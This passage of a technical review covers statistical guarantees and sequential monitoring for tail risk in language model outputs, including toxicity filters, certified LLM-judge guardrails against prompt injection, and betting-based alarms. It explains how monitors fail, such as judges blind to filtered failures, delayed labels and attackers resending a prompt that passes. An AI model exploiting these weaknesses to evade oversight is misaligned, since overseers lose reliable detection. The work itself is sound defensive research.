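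The experiments do not measure how often the bounds hold. The L-statistic and DKW results are averages over only 15 random splits, and the Berk-Jones results are averages over three because the Berk-Jones critical value was slow to compute.

The system met the same limit with every machine scorer, so a better scorer did not make it safer, but it did let the system keep more harmless answers. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are toxic and the filter must remove all of them. If the scorer ranks those 10 as the most toxic, the filter keeps the other 90. If the scorer ranks one of them in the middle, the threshold has to drop to that answer, and the filter also removes about 40 harmless answers.

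### The cost of sampling again

When the filter blocks an answer, the system can request another from the model instead of refusing. If an answer to a given prompt passes the filter with probability a, the system needs 1/a attempts on average. Chen and colleagues measure efficiency by averaging 1/a over prompts. Of the three methods, the L-statistic needed the fewest attempts on average in every setting, and this average fell at every β as the correlation between the scorers rose.

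A few difficult prompts can account for most of the attempts needed to get passing answers. If 90 percent of prompts have a passing rate of 0.95 and 10 percent have a rate of 0.05, the average is 2.9 attempts per prompt, and the difficult tenth accounts for two thirds of all attempts. If no answer to a prompt can pass, the expected number of attempts is infinite. Estimates from 40 answers are also unreliable for difficult prompts, since a prompt with a passing rate of 0.05 has no passing answers among the 40 about 13 percent of the time.

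Chen and colleagues recommend sampling until an answer passes the filter as the most efficient way to deploy it, but this does not quite match their calibration. During calibration, a prompt whose answers all fail the filter has a loss of 0 because the system declines to respond. In deployment, the system would keep sampling until an answer passes, and that answer may be toxic. The guarantee therefore applies only if the deployed system follows the calibration procedure, with the same maximum number of attempts, the same perplexity and overlap rules, and a refusal when no answer passes.

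### Newer systems

The models in both studies date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than those now in use. Chen and colleagues used the base version of LLaMA 2 7B, which had no safety training. The procedures treat the model as a black box, so they apply unchanged to current systems, but the measured risks, thresholds and amounts of sampling do not carry over. If severe failures are rarer in newer models, calibration needs larger samples than these studies used.

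Much of the later work controls something other than a tail measure of generated text. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists conformal methods that improve factual accuracy, trade off helpfulness against harmlessness, and pass a case to a stronger judge when a weaker one lacks confidence. The paper itself builds on a method that controls average risk over a long run of decisions.

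*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the prompt experiments. Its guardrail is a general-purpose language model that reads each request and decides whether to block it. Many hosted models do not reveal the probabilities behind their answers, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and can only change the guardrail's instructions. The goal is to let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below α.

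The simpler of the two procedures generates a pool of prompts from training data and bounds each prompt's missed-attack rate with the Clopper-Pearson method and Bonferroni's correction. It then picks the certified prompt that blocks the fewest harmless requests. For 20 prompts and δ = 0.05, certifying a missed-attack rate of at most 5 percent takes at least 117 attacks, and certifying a rate of at most 1 percent takes at least 597, even if the guardrail misses none.

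That procedure can only certify prompts that someone has already written. The second procedure therefore rewrites prompts in response to the certification results. This would normally invalidate the guarantee, because the new candidates depend on the calibration data. Jawad and colleagues limit how much information the search gets from those data, using a technique called Guess-and-Check.

1. The algorithm bounds a new prompt's missed-attack rate on the training data. If the bound is above α, the prompt fails and the calibration data stay untouched.
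2. Otherwise the algorithm computes the bound on the calibration data. If this is lower than the training bound, the search receives only the training bound, so all it learns is that the check succeeded.
3. If it is not lower, the search receives a rounded version of the calibration result, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the search ends.

Each check uses a share of δ, and the shares cannot add up to more than δ. In tests on four datasets, the selected prompts stayed within the limit on held-out data. The datasets covered prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model), leaks of the system prompt and disclosure of sensitive information. The adaptive search helped most when no certifiable prompt in the fixed pool let most harmless requests through.

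Other researchers change the model instead of certifying it. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer specify improvements at chosen quantiles of a reward score, because training for the average reward does not sufficiently control rare harmful conversations and insecure code. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that takes a risk level as an input, concentrating on the worst share of the model's answers at that level. Some of its tests use Pythia-70M, which is very small by current standards. Training for a better tail does not by itself bound the tail, but a developer can calibrate the trained model on fresh data with any of the methods above.

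### Users who adapt

All of these guarantees apply to a fixed population of prompts. Zollo and colleagues propose red-team data as a stand-in for hostile users, but acknowledge that a population a developer could easily anticipate would not be truly adversarial. Attackers choose their prompts after the developer has chosen the filter, and they reuse the ones that work. Jawad and colleagues run their guardrail deterministically, so the same request always gets the same verdict. Even if the guardrail misses only 1 percent of a thousand different attacks, an attacker who finds one of the ten that get through can resend it and it will pass every time.

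A developer can still bound the CVaR if attackers send at most a small share q of the prompts and the other users behave as they did during calibration. Each attacker's prompt may cause the maximum loss of 1, but the reweighting definition of CVaR gives no prompt more than 1/(1−β) times its original weight, so attackers raise the CVaR by at most q/(1−β). With q = 1 percent, a certified CVaR bound of 0.25 at level 0.9 becomes 0.35. At level 0.99 the increase is 1, which equals the maximum loss, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

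Some methods drop the assumption of a fixed population and adjust the threshold as losses come in. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) tests one such method on toxicity, simulating shifts by making the sampling gradually favour a model's most toxic answers. It too counts a refusal as a loss of zero.

### When the judge is a model

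A language model's errors matter much more when it supplies the loss than when it only filters answers. Chen and colleagues use the machine score only to filter answers, so their guarantee still concerns human judgement however poor the scorer is. In the chatbot experiment of Zollo and colleagues, a classifier supplies the loss, so its errors directly affect the bound.

Using the same model as both filter and judge is worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are severe and the judge recognises 80 of them. Filtering removes those 80 and leaves the 20 that the judge scores as harmless. A bound computed from the judge's scores would then suggest that severe failures are almost absent, although about 0.2 percent of the released answers are severe. Measuring the judge's accuracy before filtering does not help, because the judge recognises 80 percent of all severe answers but none of those that remain.

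Rating a random sample of the released answers by hand avoids this, and because CVaR is subadditive, a developer can combine a few human ratings with many machine ones. The human score is at most the judge's score plus the shortfall, which is the amount by which the judge rated the answer too low, or 0 if it did not. The CVaR of the human score is therefore at most the CVaR of the judge's score plus the CVaR of the shortfall. The developer can bound the first from a very large machine-rated sample and the second from a smaller human-rated one. If the maximum loss is 1 and people find no shortfall in 1,000 released answers, the second term is at most 0.06 at level 0.95, with 95 percent confidence. The probability that the combined bound fails is at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities.

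### Limits that a refusal can satisfy

If a refusal has a loss of 0, a chatbot can satisfy any limit by refusing every prompt. Partial refusal also lowers the measured risk, so the limit protects users who get answers less than it appears to. If a chatbot refuses half of all prompts, the worst 5 percent of all prompts are the worst 10 percent of the answered ones, so a limit on the CVaR at level 0.95 limits the CVaR only at level 0.9 for users who get answers. Likewise, a severe failure rate of 1 percent over all prompts is 2 percent among the answered ones.

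Jawad and colleagues bound attacks and harmless requests separately, which makes the downside of blocking explicit. With 20 candidate prompts, 1,000 harmless calibration requests and a 5 percent chance of error, the selected prompt's pass rate for harmless requests is within 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt's. This guarantee is relative to the other certified prompts, all of which may block many harmless requests. To get an absolute figure, a developer can treat a wrongly blocked request as a second yes-or-no loss and bound its rate too. If a prompt fixed in advance blocks 50 of 1,000 harmless requests, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 6.3 percent.

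## Tracking quantiles and tail risk in deployed systems

The guarantees so far assume that the developer fixes the size of the calibration sample in advance and analyses it once. After release, the system keeps producing outputs, and the people who use or attack it change their behaviour. A developer who keeps rating some of the outputs can check each day whether the tail risk is still within its limit. But if the developer uses a fixed-sample bound at every check, the probability that it fails at least once is far higher than δ.

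### The cost of looking every day

Suppose a developer requires that at most 1 percent of a chatbot's outputs score above a limit α. As before, 299 rated outputs with none above α are enough to certify this with 95 percent confidence. Now suppose the true rate is slightly above 1 percent, so that any certificate is wrong. If the developer rates 299 fresh outputs every day until a batch has none above α, each batch has about a 5 percent chance of producing a wrong certificate. The chance of a wrong certificate within 30 days is then about 79 percent.

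Pooling the ratings reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With larger samples, the fixed-sample rule allows a few outputs above α, up to four in 913. Suppose a developer applies the tests that allow zero to four such outputs as the ratings accumulate, and stops at the first pass. This procedure certifies the bad system about 12 percent of the time, although each test alone does so at most 5 percent of the time, and further checks raise the figure. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, prove that if the losses are continuous and the checking never stops, a bound whose margin shrinks like 1/√t with sample size t, as fixed-sample margins do, is certain to fail at some t.

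Repeatedly checking a bound designed for a single sample size also raises the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated yes-or-no data with a true mean of 0.6 and computed a normal-approximation lower bound on the mean at δ = 0.1 for 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. At any single sample size, the bound failed in about 10 percent of runs, as intended. But the share of runs in which it had failed at least once soon exceeded 10 percent.

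Bonferroni's correction can fix this by giving each check a share of δ, but the resulting bounds are loose. If the i-th check gets δ/2ⁱ and the developer checks after every 25 observations, the margin in this simulation levels off at about 0.12. Shares proportional to 1/i² let the margin keep shrinking, but the bound was still looser at every sample size than one designed for continuous checking.

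### Confidence sequences for a quantile

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes it from an ordinary interval by the placement of "for every t" inside the probability statement. The developer can therefore check the bounds at any time and stop for any reason, including one found in the data.

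Howard and Ramdas trace the idea to a confidence sequence for the median that Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967. The simplest way to construct an upper bound on any β-quantile q of a continuous loss has four steps.

1. Each loss is at or below q with probability β, so S, the number of such losses among the first t, behaves like a count of heads from a biased coin.
2. For a constant λ > 0, the quantity exp(λ(S − βt) − λ²t/8) starts at 1, and each new loss multiplies it by a factor whose mean is at most 1.
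3. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, a non-negative process of this kind has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.
4. With probability at least 1−δ, S therefore stays below t(β + u) at every t, where u = ln(1/δ)/(λt) + λ/8. Whenever it does, the loss whose rank is t(β + u), rounded up, is an upper bound on q.

The margin u never falls below λ/8. With λ = 0.1 the floor is 0.0125, so β + u is always above 1 for the 0.99-quantile and no finite bound ever appears. A smaller λ lowers the floor but makes the early bounds wider. Howard and Ramdas remove the floor by dividing time into periods, each longer than the last by a constant factor, and giving each period its own λ and its own share of δ. They also replace the inequality in the second step with one that takes account of the smaller variance in the tails. The one-sided margin becomes

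u = 1.5 √(β(1−β)ℓ) + 0.8ℓ, where ℓ = ( 1.4 ln ln(2.1t) + ln(5/δ) ) / t

The table compares it with the fixed-sample rule at β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. The bound is tighter when more losses lie above it.

| Losses rated | Losses above the bound, one look | Losses above the bound, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | no finite bound |
| 1,000 | 4 | no finite bound |
| 10,000 | 83 | about 50 |
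| 100,000 | about 950 | about 860 |

This confidence sequence gives its first finite bound after about 2,800 losses, and its margin is then between two and a half and three times the fixed-sample one. Howard and Ramdas also give a second sequence whose margin shrinks slightly more slowly in the long run but is usually narrower at practical sample sizes. The developer can tune this second sequence to a sample size m. It loosens quickly below about m/2 and slowly above m, so Howard and Ramdas recommend setting m near the smallest sample size at which the developer wants a bound.

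The DKW inequality has a version for continuous checking too. With probability at least 95 percent, the empirical CDF is never further from the true one, at any loss and any sample size, than

0.85 √( (ln ln(et) + 8.3) / t )

where e is the base of natural logarithms. At 10,000 losses this is 0.028, compared with 0.014 for the two-sided fixed-sample inequality. Since the width roughly doubles, the developer needs about four times as much data. The band first bounds the 0.99-quantile after about 78,000 losses, instead of about 18,400. In return, the staircase arguments for bands apply at every moment, so the developer can read off the mean, a quantile or the CVaR on any day and choose among them afterwards. For losses between 0 and 1, the band's margin for the CVaR at level 0.95 can still be 0.55 after 10,000 losses.

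These results assume independent draws from one distribution. If someone chooses the prompts in response to earlier answers, the true CDF can change at every step, so the natural target is its running average. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026) explains that an adaptively chosen sequence can keep the empirical CDF away from that average at some threshold indefinitely. A test at one threshold fixed beforehand doesn't have this weakness.

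### A betting test for one quantile

Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system exceeds its limit too often. After each rated output, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ( exceedance − (1−β) )

where the exceedance is 1 if the loss is above α and 0 otherwise. (From here on, λ is the size of a bet, not the setting of a filter.) It must lie between 0 and 1/(1−β), so that the wealth cannot become negative. The gambler may change it from one output to the next using only what has already happened. An alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

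If the next loss exceeds α with probability at most 1−β, whatever has happened before, the multiplier has a mean of at most 1. No rule for when to stop can then raise the gambler's expected final wealth above the initial 1. One such rule is to stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ. If that happened with probability greater than δ, the expected final wealth would be greater than δ × 1/δ = 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most δ over the system's whole life, however often the developer looks.

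Suppose the limit is 1 percent, the true rate rises to 2 percent, and δ = 0.05, so the alarm sounds at a wealth of 20. The best bet is λ = 1.01, which doubles the wealth at each exceedance and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 otherwise. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.0039

per output. It has to reach ln 20, or 3.00, which takes about 765 outputs on average. By then there have been about 15 exceedances where the limit allows for about 8. The last exceedance usually carries the wealth past 20, which adds at most 177 outputs to the average.

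| True exceedance rate (limit 1%) | Average number of outputs before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2,700 to 3,100 |
| 2% | 765 to 942 |
| 5% | 73 to 112 |
| 10% | 21 to 37 |

Rarer failures take proportionally longer to detect. If the limit is 0.1 percent and the true rate is 0.2 percent, the gambler needs at least 7,700 outputs on average.

These figures assume that the gambler knows the new rate. A bet tuned to 2 percent tends to lose money over time if the true rate is below 1.44 percent, and the alarm may then never sound. The initial wealth can instead be split equally among ten gamblers with different bets, and their total is still a fair game. The total reaches 20 by the time the best of the ten has multiplied its share by 200, which takes about 1,350 outputs on average at a rate of 2 percent. Another option is to set λ from the mean and variance of past losses. With exceedances this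 rare, the usual shortcut formula stakes only about half the best amount and would need about 950 outputs even if the estimates were exact.

The same game can certify a system if the gambler bets against exceedances. A gambler who stakes the maximum multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99 at each output without an exceedance and reaches 20 after 299 such outputs, the same number as in the fixed-sample test. However, a single exceedance reduces the wealth to zero. A gambler who bets less keeps some wealth after an exceedance, and needs about 1,940 outputs on average to certify a system with a true exceedance rate of 0.5 percent.

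A change is also harder to detect after a long period without one. If the rate is exactly 1 percent for the first 10,000 outputs, the gambler with λ = 1.01 loses nearly everything and needs about 8,000 outputs at the new rate just to get back to a wealth of 1. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an older solution, due to Gary Lorden, which starts a new test at every output and sounds an alarm when any of the tests does. False alarms are then certain to occur eventually, so the guarantee is instead that the first one takes at least 1/δ outputs on average, which is only 20 at δ = 0.05. With δ set to one in a million, that average is at least a million outputs, and a rise from 1 to 2 percent takes about 3,500 outputs to detect, whenever it happens.

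If a user sends the same bad question five times in a row and every answer exceeds α, the wealth doubles five times, reaches 32 and sets off the alarm, even if the long-run rate of such answers is still 1 percent. The test has worked correctly, since the first four answers made the fifth almost certain to exceed α. To track the population's rate, the developer should score outputs drawn at random from the day's traffic instead of consecutive ones.

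### Betting on CVaR

For CVaR, the gambler has to bet on the size of the losses as well as their number. Banks face this problem because the Basel rules on market risk require them to check their forecasts of expected shortfall (CVaR) against actual losses. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, note that many existing checks rely on restrictive models, work only for a fixed sample size or reach their stated error rate only in large samples. Wang, Wang and Ziegel developed a betting test without these drawbacks. For a limit r on the CVaR and a known quantile z at the same level, it computes for each loss x

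e = max(x − z, 0) / ( (1−β)(r − z) )

The numerator is the actual excess over the quantile. The denominator is the largest average excess that the limit allows, according to Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. If the CVaR is at most r, the mean of e is at most 1. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-value and the method e-backtesting. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ + λe each time.

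With the limits from the earlier example, a VaR of 0.1 and a CVaR of 0.3 at level 0.95, e is 100 × (x − 0.1) for a loss x above 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A loss of 0.3 therefore gives e = 20, and a severe failure with a loss of 1 gives e = 90. If 1.11 percent of outputs have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0.1, the CVaR is at its limit. If severe failures then become twice as common, the CVaR rises to 0.5, and the best betting strategy needs about 690 outputs on average to detect the change at δ = 0.05. A bank that records one loss per trading day would need almost three years to collect that many.

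Counting losses above r would not work here. A CVaR of at most 0.3 implies that at most 5 percent of losses exceed 0.3, but the share rose only from 1.1 to 2.2 percent, so a gambler who bets on the count keeps losing. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) cites a general result by Wang, Wang and Ziegel that no non-negative statistic computed from only one loss and the CVaR forecast can have a mean of at most 1 whenever the forecast is high enough and above 1 whenever it is too low.

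The test therefore needs the true quantile, and using an estimate can make it invalid. If the 20 toxicity scores from the first section are the whole population, their CVaR at level 0.75 is 0.394 and their quantile is 0.10. With r = 0.394 and z = 0.20, the mean of e is 1.13, even though the CVaR is exactly at its limit. The game then favours the gambler, so the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds. This happens for any wrong z, too high or too low, because the expression of Rockafellar and Uryasev is smallest at the true quantile.

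Wang and Yu get round this for independent losses from one distribution in four steps.

1. Use a calibration sample to find a value that lies below the true quantile with probability at least 99.9 percent.
2. Run a separate game for every candidate quantile between that value and r.
3. Follow the smallest wealth among all these games. The true quantile is one of the candidates, so the smallest wealth is never above that of a fair game.
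4. Cap the result at 40 and divide it by 1.04, to allow for the 0.1 percent chance that the first step failed.

The result can be at most 38, which is enough to trigger an alarm at 20. Wang and Yu consider independent losses unrealistic in finance, so they also give a version for losses that follow AR-GARCH, a standard model in which volatility changes over time. Neither version gives a distribution-free test for a changing system. If a chatbot's quantile drifts while its CVaR stays within the limit, the quantile estimated from the calibration sample is out of date, and an alarm may be false.

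Certifying a CVaR is easier. If the CVaR is above r, the expression of Rockafellar and Uryasev is above r at every z, so any z fixed in advance gives a valid game for betting that the risk is low. The excess of the loss over z must have a known maximum, as in the fixed-sample case, because otherwise a bet against large losses could lose more than the gambler has. This also suggests a practical monitor for a system certified with a fixed z. The certificate puts an upper bound on the mean excess over z, and the developer can test that bound directly, without knowing the quantile. An alarm means that the mean excess is now above the bound, although the CVaR may still be within the limit.

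If losses have a known maximum, the developer can use the time-uniform DKW band to build a confidence sequence for the CVaR. Wang and Yu mention 2021 bounds by Agrawal and colleagues that instead assume a known limit on a higher moment of the loss.

### Shifts of unknown form

The reweighting method for language model prompts assumes that only the mix of inputs changes. A monitor based on measured losses can be used without knowing what has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed theirs to ignore harmless changes, so that a developer doesn't retrain a model that still works. They compute an upper bound on the model's risk from held-out data and a lower confidence sequence for its average risk in deployment. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance. If each bound has failure probability δ/2, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most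 δ.

In one experiment, they trained a classifier on clean images of handwritten digits and fed it corrupted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points on the error rate. Of the corruptions they tried, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though a person would probably find those images the easiest to read. In another experiment, prediction sets for photographs were supposed to miss the right label at most 10 percent of the time, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off the alarm.

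These tolerances are much too coarse for rare failures. In the simulations, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate with 1,000 held-out cases. With a tolerance of 5 points, no amount of data could then trigger an alarm unless the error rate rose by roughly 7.5 points. The method allows a fixed limit, which is better for an exceedance rate near 1 percent. An average over the whole deployment also reacts slowly. If the rate is 1 percent for 10,000 outputs and then 2 percent for the next 1,000, the average is only 1.09 percent.

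Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the risk at each moment instead of its average. They use the betting game with any loss between 0 and 1 in place of the exceedance. The false-alarm guarantee holds under any change in the data and any dependence between outputs. They ran one game for each of about 100 thresholds, with a risk limit of 0.1 and δ = 0.1, and repeated each experiment 50 times. For comparison, they raised an alarm whenever a plain average of the losses exceeded the limit.

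The data came from three sources. In the first, unfamiliar photographs gradually replaced familiar ones, and the model had to flag the unfamiliar ones. The second was satellite images from 2013 to 2017, which a model trained on earlier years had to classify by land use. The third was about 12,000 measurements from a ship's gas turbine, taken as its compressor wore out. In the table, the delay is the average number of observations between the risk passing the limit and the alarm.

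| Data and observations used | Plain average: delay | Plain average: thresholds with too many false alarms | Betting: delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, all | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| Photographs, last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite images, all | 166 | 2% | 262 |
| Turbine, all | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 |
| Turbine, last 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 |

The betting test raised no false alarms in these runs. Its delays vary widely between thresholds, and the average of 394 in the last row has a standard deviation of 514. Batches of 50 observations reduced the delay on the photographs from 563 steps to 414, but each step then needed 50 labels instead of one.

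Using only recent observations shortened the delays, most of all for the turbine, where the risk stayed low for a long time before it rose. Choosing λ from a window of recent observations keeps the lifetime guarantee, because λ may depend on the past in any way. But if the developer also recomputes the wealth from the window alone, each step in effect starts a new test, and the guarantee no longer applies, regardless of the results in 50 runs.

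These experiments provide little evidence about how quickly severe failures can be detected, because a 10 percent limit is easy to test. At δ = 0.05, the best gambler needs about 67 observations to detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent, compared with 765 for a rise from 1 to 2 percent.

### Late, missing and substitute labels

Timans and colleagues assume that the true label arrives right after each decision. For a chatbot, someone has to rate the answer first, and ratings are scarce. Suppose a system produces ten million outputs a day and raters score 500 of them, chosen at random. Collecting the 765 ratings needed to detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent in the share of outputs above the limit takes about a day and a half. In that time the system produces about 300,000 outputs above the limit, twice as many as it should. If each rating arrives a week late, the system produces another 1.4 million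 such outputs before the rise is detected.

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for delayed labels, and a constant delay only postpones the alarm. Delays that depend on the outcome are more dangerous. If harmless answers are labeled the same day but suspected severe ones go to a panel for a month, the system will appear safe for that month. The developer can avoid this by processing outputs in the order they occurred and waiting for each label. When testing for an alarm, it is quicker to count every missing label as harmless. This can only lower the wealth, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. To certify the system, the developer has to count missing labels as exceedances instead. User complaints cannot replace a random sample, because people complain mainly about bad answers, and their exceedance rate can't be used to estimate the rate among all answers.

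Another model can score every output at once, and a few human ratings can correct its errors. The developer gives each output a random chance π of a human rating and replaces its loss with

judge's score + (human score − judge's score) / π

where the second term is 0 for outputs without a human rating. The mean of this quantity equals the mean human score, however bad the judge is. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this general idea, known as prediction-powered inference, to monitoring. It works best when the judge recognises the new failures. If it misses them, only the human ratings contain any evidence, and with π = 0.01 each missed failure that a person does find counts as 100. The gambler must bet very cautiously on such a quantity, so the test may be no faster than one based on the human ratings alone.

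Some monitors use no labels and look for changes in the inputs or the model's confidence. They react quickly, but Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that changes in the data are often harmless. These monitors can also miss a failure that leaves the inputs and confidence looking normal.

### After an alarm

An alarm is evidence that the risk was above the limit at some time since the test began, but it doesn't identify the cause, and the risk may have fallen since. If a single attack is responsible, blocking it may be enough. Otherwise the quickest response is a stricter setting. For a filter like that of Chen and colleagues, the developer can compute the losses at any stricter threshold from answers that people have already rated, because a stricter filter shows a subset of them. A looser filter would also show answers that nobody has rated.

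Timans and colleagues keep a list of thresholds that have not set off an alarm. Their guarantee covers each threshold separately over time, so a developer who picks a replacement from the list at each step needs a further correction for the guarantee to hold. A threshold that has not set off an alarm may also still be unsafe, particularly early in the test, when little evidence has accumulated.

The developer needs a fresh calibration sample to certify the new setting. Ratings from before the change come from the old population, and those from just before the alarm are unrepresentative because alarms tend to follow unusually bad runs. The next test also needs its own failure probability. If the k-th test uses 6δ/(π²k²), where π is now the usual constant, the probability of any false alarm is at most δ, however many tests are run.

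A system can also adjust itself continuously. Rolling risk control, a method by Feldman and colleagues, makes prediction sets larger after each high loss and smaller after each low one. Timans and colleagues show that it adds up the same evidence as a simple betting test but uses it to move the threshold instead of raising an alarm. Its guarantee covers the long-run average loss, so a month of low losses can offset a week of severe failures.

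Recorded data cannot show how well any of these responses works, because the data stay the same whatever the monitor does and the labels arrive on schedule. In a live system, a stricter filter changes which answers people see and rate, and attackers who notice it will change their prompts. The monitoring experiments of Podkopaev and Ramdas, Timans and colleagues, and Wang and Yu used simulations, altered image collections and existing records such as past losses on the NASDAQ stock index, not live systems.
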